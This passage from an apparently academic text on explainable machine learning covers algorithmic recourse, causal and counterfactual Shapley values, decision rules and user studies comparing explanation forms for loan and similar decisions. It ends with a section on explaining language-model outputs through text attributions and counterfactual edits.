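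Researchers have proved that the easiest action that would change a model's decision is never harder than acting on the nearest counterfactual, provided that people can carry out both. In German credit data, a model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower. In the nearest counterfactual, he was 38. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, acting on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest action when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures assume that the researchers' causal model is correct, and they depend on how one weighs a year of waiting against a smaller loan.

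A causal model also allows for features that people can change only indirectly. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may rise when they save more. Some actions add to an existing process instead of replacing it. For instance, an applicant who borrows $5,000 from relatives can still save 30% of each month's pay.

To calculate all this, the lender must know the causal graph and the equations, and no unmeasured factor may influence more than one feature. Karimi and colleagues admit that people rarely know the true causal model. They reply that ignoring causes also requires an assumption, either that the features are independent or that people can change one without any effort to hold the others constant. The reply is fair, but a lender without the equations still can't do the calculation.

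### Assumptions that a causal model doesn't remove

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine explanations that highlight a few features and withhold the rest. Besides the assumption that training data can put all features on a common scale, they identify these:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. Karimi and colleagues cite them for the case of a better-paid job, which changes both income and length of employment.
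- The features matter only for this decision. In reality, someone who takes night shifts to qualify for a loan may lose more at home than the loan is worth.
- The model stays the same over time.
- The model is monotonic, so going further in the recommended direction never hurts. The loan model in the previous section that refuses people with both a guarantor and a high income breaks this assumption.
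- The outcome is binary. But lenders also set interest rates, and the smallest change that secures a loan may secure it at the worst rate.

A causal model mainly helps link features to actions, but the lender can't learn from it what else matters in the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues also warn that choosing which features to highlight gives decision makers unchecked power, and that making explanations more useful conflicts with keeping the model hidden.

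### Being accepted and being creditworthy

An action can reverse a decision without changing what the model is supposed to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor might get in by hiding their symptoms with cough drops, but would be just as infectious. König and colleagues call a better prediction *acceptance* and a better true outcome *improvement*. Counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues aim only at acceptance.

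Their own method finds the easiest action after which the true outcome is good with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. It therefore recommends changing only causes of the outcome, such as vaccination status. If the predictor is accurate, it will usually accept people who take the recommended action. If it accepts anyone whose estimated probability of a good outcome is above 50%, a 95% chance of a good outcome implies at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

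In one experiment, a model predicted programmers' skill from features such as their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The acceptance-focused methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more contributions. In all three settings where gaming the model like this could get people accepted, these methods had improvement rates close to zero. The improvement-focused method reliably made people better qualified, but its recommendations took more effort to follow, and the experimenters gave it the correct causal model.

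An applicant might reasonably prefer the easier advice, but many others will follow it too, and the feature it targets will no longer be predictive when the next model is trained. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with college data and a model that predicts first-year grades. After retraining on data that included people who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate among such people fell by nearly 80% for counterfactuals and for acceptance-focused causal recourse, but didn't fall for improvement-focused recourse. The simulation made gaming the model easier than improving, so the result is not an estimate of how often recourse fails in practice.

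A retrained model can reject people even after they have really improved. In an example from the same paper, 55% of existing graduates are qualified for a job, and the firm accepts any group in which at least half the people are qualified. The people it rejects have no degree and lack a trait that matters for the work. If they all got degrees, only 18% of them would be qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all graduates drops to 43%, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree.

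Lenders can try to anticipate these reactions. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models on the data that would exist after applicants had followed the advice. These models did better than ones that ignored the reactions, especially when applicants responded strongly. But on one loan dataset, repeated full retraining never settled on a stable model when the response was strong. The method also requires a known causal model.

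What counts as improvement depends on what the lender wants to predict. For the applicant in our three-feature example, finding a guarantor is an improvement if the lender wants to predict whether it will get its money back, but not if it wants to predict whether the borrower can repay. Advice about improvement also does little to help someone contest a decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup consider a person whose country of origin raised their predicted Covid risk through a spurious association. To contest the prediction, that person needs to know that their country of origin affected it, even though it doesn't cause infection and they can't change it.

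### Attributions that use causal knowledge

Shapley values can also account for causes in the world, which changes the scores. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated data, the average income is $100,000 and average savings are $30,000, so the average total is $250,000. The applicant's total is $200,000, so the scores must add up to −$50,000.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) favour marginal Shapley values, which treat only the model's inputs as causes and ignore how the features are connected in the real world. Income and savings each get a value of −$25,000. Calculating these values requires no causal knowledge about applicants, but they don't show that low income is partly why the savings are low.

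To show this, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and lets the user weight some orders of revealing the features more heavily than others. If we reveal causes before effects, income comes first and lowers the expected total by $62,500, to $187,500. Savings then raise it by $12,500, because the applicant saves more than people with that income usually do. The opposite order would favour immediate causes over distant ones. If we know nothing about the causal order, we weight all orders equally and get ordinary Shapley values.

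Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, keep all feature orders but change the payoff. When we reveal a feature, we calculate the expected output after intervening in the world to set that feature to the applicant's value, including any effects on other features. Income then scores −$43,750 and savings −$6,250. The package *shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal values. Both require the user to specify at least a partial causal order, and causal values also require the user to state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

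The same payoff also works for outcomes other than a model's output, such as whether borrowers actually repay. For these outcomes, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the causal graph is known and that the graph and the data together determine the effect of every intervention. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), we can verify the second assumption by checking each variable once rather than every set of variables.

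Averages over a population may still be wrong about an individual. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, therefore ask how this individual's outcome would have differed. They define three quantities:

- The *natural total effect* of a set of variables is the actual outcome minus the average outcome the same individual would have had if those variables had taken values drawn from the population.
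- The *generalized direct effect* of a variable is how much it adds to the natural total effect of a set.
- The *counterfactual Shapley value* is the average of a variable's generalized direct effects over all orders.

In our linear example, these values equal the causal ones. They can differ when a variable affects some individuals and not others. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on coloured digits in which every zero was white, so changing the hue of a zero had no effect. Shapley values based on interventions still gave hue some credit for zeros. The counterfactual values allowed for a score of 0, which is correct, but the researchers could calculate only upper and lower bounds for them, because even data from interventions don't determine what would have happened to one individual.

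| Shapley values | Income | Savings | What they explain | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −$25,000 | −$25,000 | how the model used its inputs | none about the world |
| Asymmetric, causes first | −$62,500 | +$12,500 | what each feature adds once we know its causes | at least a partial causal order |
| Causal | −$43,750 | −$6,250 | what setting features in the world does on average | a causal order and any hidden common causes |
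| Counterfactual | −$43,750 | −$6,250 | what the features did for this individual | a causal model, or bounds if it is only partly known |

The choice among them depends on the question. An engineer checking the model wants the marginal values, while someone asking how poverty leads to refusals wants values that credit income with its effect on savings. The applicant cannot learn from any of these scores that a pay rise of $10,000 would be enough for approval.

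### A rule describes a region, not a route

Karimi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. The same is true of a rule, except that it describes a region instead of one point. For the lender in their example, the rule "if income is below $85,000 and savings are below $28,000, refuse" has no exceptions. The applicant can leave this region by earning $85,000. The rule is true whether or not savings then rise too, but the lender's decision depends on it. If savings rise to $28,000, the lender approves the loan, but if they stay at $25,000, the total is only $210,000 and the lender refuses again.

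A rule for approval can also mislead because meeting one condition can break another. In the example from Plečko and colleagues, the rule "if income is at least 1.5 and spending is at most 0.5, approve" is also exact. But an applicant who raises their income to 1.5 and spends half of the increase now spends 0.75, which is over the limit.

We can state such rules without causal knowledge, but turning them into advice requires as much of it as any other form of recourse. Their advantage is that each rule covers a region, which leaves room for error in predicting the effects of a change. If a lender can predict the effects of a pay rise only roughly, it can check whether all the likely results fall inside a region where the model always approves.

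### When the causal model is wrong

Data alone often can't show which way a causal link runs. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the data fit two causal graphs equally well, one where savings reduce debt and one where debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder action, which sets both savings and debt, works under both.

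Li and colleagues fit equations to every graph compatible with the data, then search for an action that works under all of them or under a chosen share. In their main tests with three features, about 94% to 99% of the recommended actions worked in the true model. With twenty features, the method found an action for only 341 of 1,000 people when it had to work under every graph, and 251 of those actions succeeded. When 80% of the graphs were enough, it found actions for 436 people. All 436 passed a fresh check on the fitted models, but only 184 worked in the true model. The looser requirement lets an action fail under up to four of the twenty graphs, and one of those may be the true graph.

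Recommended actions can also fail when the graph is right but the equations are wrong. In another simulation, the researchers supplied the correct graph but fitted straight lines to curved relationships, and only 64.8% of the recommended actions worked. A flexible method that allows for uncertainty about the equations raised this to 99.4%, though it found actions for somewhat fewer people.

All these figures come from simulated or partly simulated data, because researchers can count true successes only if they know the true causal model. The figures show that recourse can fail often even when the fitted models pass every check, but they don't measure how often real applicants fail after following such advice.

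Better experiments would not remove all the uncertainty. Plečko and colleagues prove this with two causal models, restated here in terms of a budgeting course. Suppose that without the course, people's credit scores are spread symmetrically around 0, and that approval requires a score of 1. In the first model, the course adds 1 to everyone's score. In the second, it changes a score of *u* to 1 − *u*. Both models predict the same distribution of scores among people who take the course, so even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish them. But an applicant with a score of 0.5 would rise to 1.5 and get the loan in the first model, and would stay at 0.5 in the second.

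People's circumstances also change between attempts. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1 and learns that attending office hours adds 1 point. If everything else stayed the same, attending would guarantee a pass the second time. But sleep and stress vary between exams, which reduces the chance of passing to one half.

They suggest collecting data on the same people before and after they act on a recommendation. A lender could do this by recording what refused applicants were told, what they changed and what happened when they applied again. It could then give later applicants an estimated chance of success instead of promising them approval.

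## What people learn from each form

A lender can check an explanation against its model, but finding out what applicants learn from it requires testing people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review that found any user testing in only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations.

The tests that do exist measure different things. Someone who has read why a model refused a loan might be able to:

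- feel that they understand the refusal
- name the features that counted
- predict the model's output for new cases
- choose a change that would reverse the refusal
- tell when to follow the model and when to overrule it, which matters more to a loan officer than to an applicant.

Causal understanding, as defined earlier, involves naming the right features and predicting the effects of changes. It does not include the feeling of understanding, although many studies measure little else.

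### One refusal, four explanations

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults, in four groups of 100, to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation, and another saw Shapley values. A third learned which loan amount and duration would have reversed the refusal. The last group saw a points system, which assigns points to each feature and approves anyone whose total passes a threshold.

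Participants rated their own understanding and then answered six questions. Two asked whether the applicant's instalment rate and years in work had counted for or against them. Two asked how to change the loan amount and duration to improve the chances of approval. The last two asked what would happen if the applicant had life insurance as property, or more past approvals from the bank. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two for each pair of questions, and the average self-rating from 1 to 7.

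| | No explanation | Shapley values | Counterfactuals | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors: right answers | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| "I understand the algorithm" | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Action: right answers | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| "I could change my request to get the loan" | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| New cases: right answers | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| "I could predict the result for another request" | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |

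Shapley values helped people most with identifying the factors behind a decision, and counterfactuals doubled their score on knowing how to get the loan. Neither helped people predict the algorithm's decisions in new cases, but people's ratings of their own understanding rose anyway. People who saw Shapley values felt better able to get the loan, though their score on how to get it barely changed. People who saw counterfactuals felt better able to predict the algorithm but did worse at it than people who had seen no explanation.

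These scores partly depend on which answers each explanation revealed. The counterfactuals covered the loan amount and duration, which are the subject of both action questions, but not the instalment rate or years in work. Shapley values normally show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which is the subject of the questions on factors. Only the points system covered everything, but people who had it answered just 61% to 68% of the questions correctly, so people can still misunderstand a model that is simple enough to read.

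Some right answers were also surprising. Asking for €3,500 would have improved the applicant's chances and asking for €1,000 would not, although most people would expect a smaller loan to be easier to get. This may be why people without an explanation scored only 0.49 on action, even though picking at random between the two definite answers would have averaged 1.

John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals distracted people from the features they left out, and warns that companies could use them to manipulate. The evidence for this is weak. The drop from 0.78 to 0.56 has a p-value of 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the nine comparisons of test scores with the baseline. Each question also offered "I don't know", and the averages don't separate that answer from a wrong one. People who had seen only two counterfactuals may have chosen "I don't know" because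 they really couldn't tell what life insurance would do.

The experiment used a single refusal and two questions per measure. The points group also had a logistic regression model instead of a neural network, so we can't attribute its better scores to the form of explanation alone. Still, the experiment seems right in its main lesson that people learn roughly what an explanation contains and overestimate how much it will help them.

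### Naming the features that counted

*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) compares attributions, rules and counterfactuals in an experiment with 280 people, who saw a model's predictions about either obesity or reoffending. Each combination of topic, form and layout (text or graphics) had 20 participants, and another 20 per topic got no explanation. For each of four cases, participants picked from a list the features they thought the model had used.

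Delaunay scored the answers by *precision*, the share of a person's picks that the explanation had mentioned. (Precision means something different for rules such as anchors.) On the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 for rules, above 0.5 for attributions, and about 0.3 for counterfactuals, which did no better than giving people no explanation. The form of explanation also significantly affected precision on the reoffending task.

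The measure behind this poor result is biased against counterfactuals because it compares people's answers with the explanation, not with the model. In Delaunay's sample case, the attribution lists five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Suppose our loan applicant reads "with a guarantor you would have been approved" and correctly guesses that the model also uses income and credit record. Their precision would be 1/3, while someone who wrongly believed that only the guarantor mattered would score 1.

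Rules also did well in a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in which people used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Warren and colleagues report that rules contrasting the recommended dose with an alternative helped people identify the decisive feature better than contrasting examples did. We would expect this, because a rule states its conditions. Identifying the feature is a modest achievement, though, because a reader can repeat a rule's conditions without knowing what happens when one of them changes.

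Whether an explanation is shown as text or graphics can also matter. In the obesity task, people picked more of the features mentioned in attributions and rules when they read these explanations as text, whereas counterfactuals worked better as graphics. The reoffending task showed no clear effect of this kind.

### Predicting the model on new cases

Results on what people learn from each form conflict, and any gains are small. Warren and colleagues tested 127 people on an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units drunk, drinking time, weight, sex, and whether the stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each prediction. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback.

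One group received counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second received causal statements, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third was told only the outcome. Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the outcome-only group 59.0%. Counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation, by fewer than four extra right answers in 80, but not significantly better than causal statements.

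The kind of feature mattered more than the form of explanation. Whichever form they saw, people got better with practice at predictions about sex and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not at those about units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues point out that current counterfactual methods do not account for this difference. A lender could tell an applicant that their credit score needs to go from "poor" to "good" instead of from 3.4 to 4.6, though the applicant would then need to know where "good" begins.

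The causal statements in this experiment were not full rules, because drinking 4 units does not put everyone over the limit. Evidence on more general rules is mixed. Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested more than 200 people in 2009 and found that they understood a system better when told why it acted as it did than when told why it did not act otherwise. But in the insulin study, neither rules nor examples helped people predict the app's recommendations.

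Hase and Bansal also got discouraging results in 2020, when they tested five methods, including LIME and Anchors, on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence in very few cases that a method helped people predict the model's output. LIME helped with tabular data, but Anchors showed no clear benefit. Real people may forget a rule or misjudge whether it applies, unlike the simulated users who did well in the original Anchors experiments.

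Attributions also have a mixed record. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) summarises several earlier studies. Cheng and colleagues found that bar charts of feature importance helped people predict the output of a college admissions model. Wang and Yin found that attributions and counterfactuals improved understanding by similar amounts when the task was to predict reoffending. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, global importance scores made people better at predicting a model's output but worse at noticing its mistakes.

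The most recent test found no benefit from any form. Röber and colleagues showed 236 people a model's estimates of house prices. One group got no explanation, and the other three got importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval-based counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. The participants later saw new houses without estimates or explanations, and all four groups were about equally good at guessing what the model would predict.

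A price is harder to predict than a yes-or-no answer, so this result doesn't directly contradict the alcohol study. But it suggests that people who can use an explanation while they can see it may not have learned how the model works.

### Choosing a change that works

Counterfactuals should work best when people want to change an outcome, and they usually do. Which counterfactual to show is still an open question. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) studied it in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, using a game in which players chose how much of five plants to feed a herd of aliens. The herd grew or shrank depending on their choice, and after every two choices they saw what would have worked better.

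The hidden rule was deliberately awkward. More of plant 2 made the herd grow, but only if the amount of plant 4 was 1 or 2, or the amount of plant 5 was at least 4. Half of the roughly 100 players saw the closest counterfactuals, and the others saw "plausible" ones, which had to come from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach more, but players who saw the closest ones learned more. The two groups did not differ in how useful they said the explanations were.

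One likely reason is that a small change makes it easier to see which feature mattered. If an explanation changes three plants at once, the player can't tell which one made the difference. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that people find an alternative more plausible the more it resembles what actually happened. The result conflicts with much of the technical work on realistic counterfactuals, at least when the goal is learning. It may not hold for loans. Players have no prior knowledge about feeding aliens, but a loan applicant can recognise absurd financial advice and may stop taking the explanation seriously.

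VanNostrand and colleagues compared single counterfactuals with interval-based ones. They told 252 people about refused loans and gave them either one value per feature, such as an income of $854, or a range, such as $412 to $1,013. Any application with all its features inside the ranges was guaranteed approval. Participants answered twelve questions of three types. They picked the change most likely to lead to approval, predicted the decision on a new application, and said which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

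People averaged 9.24 right answers with intervals and 5.46 with single counterfactuals, and they did better with intervals on all three types of question. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a diagram made no significant difference to the scores, though people were about two minutes faster with diagrams than with sentences.

Participants' comments help explain the gap. With intervals, people could check whether each value fell inside its range. With single counterfactuals, 45 of 125 people judged by closeness, assuming that an application similar to the counterfactual would probably be approved. This assumption can be wrong, because the model may reject an application with an income slightly below the stated figure and approve one with a much higher income.

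The questions suited the intervals, because the researchers wrote the answer options by shifting values relative to the explanation. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it does not show how much either kind helped. But intervals do have an advantage for applicants, who can rarely match a single counterfactual exactly. Showing several counterfactuals may be a simpler remedy. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactuals for a loan decision gave people a better understanding than one did.

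There is little direct evidence on how well people can use rules to work out which changes would alter a system's output. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which people who had a system's complete rules could predict its output accurately and quickly. The same people did worse, and found the task harder, when asked whether the output would change if one input changed. A complete list of rules determines all the counterfactuals, but people find it hard to derive them, so a lender that has the rules should still state the counterfactuals.

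### Deciding with the model's help

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested whether explanations help people accept a model's loan recommendations when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. The 288 participants each approved or refused eight loans, working without a model, with a model's prediction alone, or with the prediction plus one of four explanations: similar cases, SHAP scores, an anchor, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The model's stated accuracy was 83%, but the researchers chose the loans so that it was right on only five of the eight.

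SHAP didn't lead to the best decisions, although the researchers had expected it to. Counterfactuals and SHAP scores both seemed to help somewhat, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.035, but neither result met the study's significance threshold of 0.01. Anchors showed no sign of an effect. The model's reported confidence mattered far more. When it was high, the odds that people would agree with the model more than tripled.

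A follow-up analysis looked separately at right and wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy from counterfactuals was 0.87 on the log-odds scale, but an adjustment of −0.84 for correct predictions cancelled nearly all of it. These coefficients suggest that counterfactuals helped people overrule the model when it was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano instead conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the model when it was right. Helping people overrule wrong predictions would be valuable, because people often follow bad advice. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and only three of the eight loans had a wrong prediction, so the finding needs replication.

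In the insulin study, however, people tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong, whether or not they had an explanation. Cau and Spano also cite an experiment on predicting incomes in which attributions seemed to make people rely more on a mistaken model. Celar and Byrne found in 2023 that people deciding whether to drive matched an app's recommendations more closely when given counterfactuals than when given causal statements, which is only good if the app is right.

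Röber and colleagues had people estimate a house's true price while looking at the model's estimate and an explanation. Only the group given interval-based counterfactuals did significantly better than the group given no explanation. It was also the only group that chose more often to let the model decide in a later round, which was generally wise because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

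The experiment found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so it does not support the paper's claim of clear evidence that intervals are superior. Compared with no explanation, ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), and importance scores had a p-value of 0.163. The safest conclusion is that intervals helped and the others may have helped a little less.

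### Feeling that one understands

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for it in people without technical training who saw SHAP explanations of a model's predictions about loan defaults. They observed 40 people in supervised sessions and tested another 107 online. Participants generalised from explanations of single cases to the whole model, and rated their understanding lower after answering questions that tested it.

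Expertise does not reliably prevent people from misreading explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and another interpretability tool. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many looked at the charts briefly, thought of a story that fitted them, and concluded that the model was reasonable.

People fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compares people's answers about information an explanation states with their answers about information it leaves unspecified. People who understood the explanations better were no better at judging which of their answers to trust. A lender can't count on careful readers to notice the gaps, so it should point them out.

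People don't always overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In Cau and Spano's study, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, although their decisions were at least as good with counterfactuals. In the alcohol study, people who received causal statements were less satisfied and trusted the app less than those who received counterfactuals, although the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate. VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who felt they understood more answered more questions correctly, but felt understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

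Preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling events in an automated home or office, such as a meeting room that stayed locked. For each event, participants ranked a causal explanation ("The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m."), a counterfactual explanation, and no explanation. They did not favor either type of explanation overall, but tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and could.

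Participants also found the wording of the causal explanations much clearer than that of the counterfactuals, with average ratings of 4.24 and 2.94, but rated their content about equally. This suggests that some of the resistance to counterfactuals comes from their grammar, and that "To get the loan, find a guarantor" may work better than "If you had had a guarantor, you would have got the loan". The study had few participants, recruited from the researchers' personal contacts, and didn't test what they understood.

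Developers usually compare counterfactual methods using computed scores, such as the number of changed features or the distance from the original case. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) checked seven such scores against human judgement. They generated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and 167 people rated them on qualities such as plausibility, detail and satisfaction.

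Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score" was significantly related to the overall rating, and the correlation was weak at 0.31. This score compares how close a counterfactual lies to real cases of its new class and to cases of other classes. On the mushroom data, several scores had correlations with the ratings of around 0.4 to 0.6 in absolute value. On the obesity data, the correlations mostly had the opposite sign, and on the heart data none were significant. Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 possible combinations of scores, but even the best models explained only a small part of the differences in ratings.

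With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a score would have to be strongly related to human judgement to replace it. The scores could still be useful, because ratings are a poor guide to learning. In the alien game, players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, but their ratings showed no difference. To find out whether explanations work, a developer has to test what people can do with them.

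### Which form helps with which task

The table summarises the evidence. Comparisons are with no explanation unless otherwise noted, and the numbers in brackets are counts of the studies described above.

| Task | Attribution | Rule | Single counterfactual | Interval-based counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the features | helps (2) | helps, and did best in the one comparison of all three forms (2) | no clear gain (2) | not tested |
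| Predicting new cases | results conflict | results conflict | results conflict: small gain, no gain or possible loss | results conflict: better than a single one in view, no gain from memory (1 each) |
| Choosing a change | no gain (1) | harder for people than predicting outputs (1); not compared with other forms | helps (1) | better than a single one (1) |
| Deciding with the model | no clear gain (2) | no clear gain (2) | no clear gain (2); may help people reject wrong predictions (1) | helps (1) |
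| Feeling of understanding | results conflict | increases it, though not in every task (2) | results conflict | more than a single one (1) |

Some of the conflicting results on new cases may come from how the tests were designed. VanNostrand and colleagues left the explanation on the screen while people predicted decisions, and intervals helped a great deal. Röber and colleagues removed it, and the benefit disappeared. The two results are compatible if people look things up in the intervals without forming a picture of the model that they can remember. The first test is closer to the situation of an applicant, who can keep the letter. A loan officer who handles hundreds of cases needs the kind of knowledge the second test measures.

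The other conflicts are harder to resolve, because the studies differ in the model, the subject, the number of features and the questions. A better experiment would explain one model in every form to comparable groups and ask questions that none of the explanations answers outright. Our loan model would be a convenient start because it has only eight profiles. Researchers could ask each participant to predict its decision on all of them, and see which applicants each form leads people to get wrong.

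## Explaining the outputs of language models

Suppose a language model refuses a loan after reading this letter: "I have no guarantor. My income is low. I missed two payments last year." A letter isn't divided into columns like a table, so anyone who wants to explain the refusal must first decide what counts as a feature. The features could be the three sentences or the fourteen words. Words are awkward units because deleting "no" from the first sentence reverses its meaning and makes it ungrammatical. Unlike with an ordinary loan model, we can also ask a language model why it refused the loan or what would have changed its answer.

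### Shapley values over pieces of text

The simplest way to hide a feature in text is to delete it instead of averaging over a reference population. Deleting "I have no guarantor" from an applicant's letter produces a letter that doesn't mention a guarantor, not one that says the applicant has one. The sentence's score therefore depends on how the model treats applicants who don't mention a guarantor.

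Scoring smaller pieces of a text takes more computation because there are more combinations of them. The letter's fourteen words have 16,384 subsets, while its three sentences have eight. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose the pieces, from single words to whole paragraphs. The tool deletes random combinations of pieces, requests ten responses to each shortened text, and records the share that pass a test the user sets, such as containing the word "no". It estimates Shapley values from these shares. For *n* pieces, the standard software uses up to 2*n* + 2,048 shortened texts, so scoring every word of a 500-word text could take 30,480 responses. CafGa's interactive version uses fewer samples to save time, which makes the estimates rougher.

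In one example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer against a restaurant. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the two sentences that contain these facts. When the user split them into phrases, the scores pointed to the facts themselves, and CafGa's fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96. (Unlike a surrogate's fidelity, this measure checks how soon the answer changes when we delete or restore the highest-scoring pieces first.)

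Shapley values don't show whether the model needed both facts or only one, so they don't support the user's conclusion that the model had reasoned correctly. Deleting each phrase separately would show whether it needed both.

Boyle and colleagues had ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, create explanations with CafGa. Four experts compared some of these explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They found the human-made version most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. MExGen saves time by scoring large pieces of text first and splitting only the highest-scoring one, so it can miss an important phrase elsewhere. The experts' choices suggest that dividing the text into sensible pieces makes scores easier to read, but the comparison was small and measured only preference. The four creators without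 machine-learning experience rated CafGa 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, so it suits developers more than applicants.

### Editing the text until the answer changes

A counterfactual for a text is an edited version that gets a different output. Random changes to words mostly produce nonsense, so researchers now use language models to write the edits. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduce a method called iFlip, which works as follows:

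1. A language model edits the text to try to get a chosen new label.
2. The model that needs explaining classifies the edited text. If it gives the new label, the search stops.
3. Otherwise the editor tries again with feedback, for up to a set number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or the editor's own written criticism of its attempt.

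Stopping at the first success matters because further edits can undo it. The table compares iFlip, using written criticism, with FIZLE, which asks once for a minimal edit. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits for both. Similarity measures how close the edited text is in meaning to the original, with a maximum of 1.

| Text | FIZLE: label changed | FIZLE: similarity | iFlip: label changed | iFlip: similarity |
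|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| News articles | 41.6% | 0.71 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 0.90 | 56.6% | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53.4% | 0.93 | 68.0% | 0.86 |

For film reviews, iFlip did better on both measures. For news articles, where the label is the topic, it more than doubled the success rate but changed the text much more. Rewriting a sport article to be about business will change its label, but reveals little about what the classifier relied on. iFlip also accepts the first edit that works, without looking for a smaller one. The classifier in these tests was BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards, so the results show how well language models write counterfactuals for another model.

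A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 such experiments to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was asked to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Renaming only one parameter also removed most of the errors, while deleting all the surrounding code made no real difference. The model was apparently relying on the usual meaning of the names instead of following the arithmetic. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, which is little for a developer trying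 to understand a puzzling error but expensive if repeated for every answer a chatbot gives.

### Rules written in concepts

The experiments on Gemma can be summarised as a rule that if the parameters are called "max" and "min", the model usually misstates the range. Finding rules for a model's behaviour in general is harder, because someone has to choose the vocabulary for stating them. Rules about single words are easy to check but miss paraphrases.

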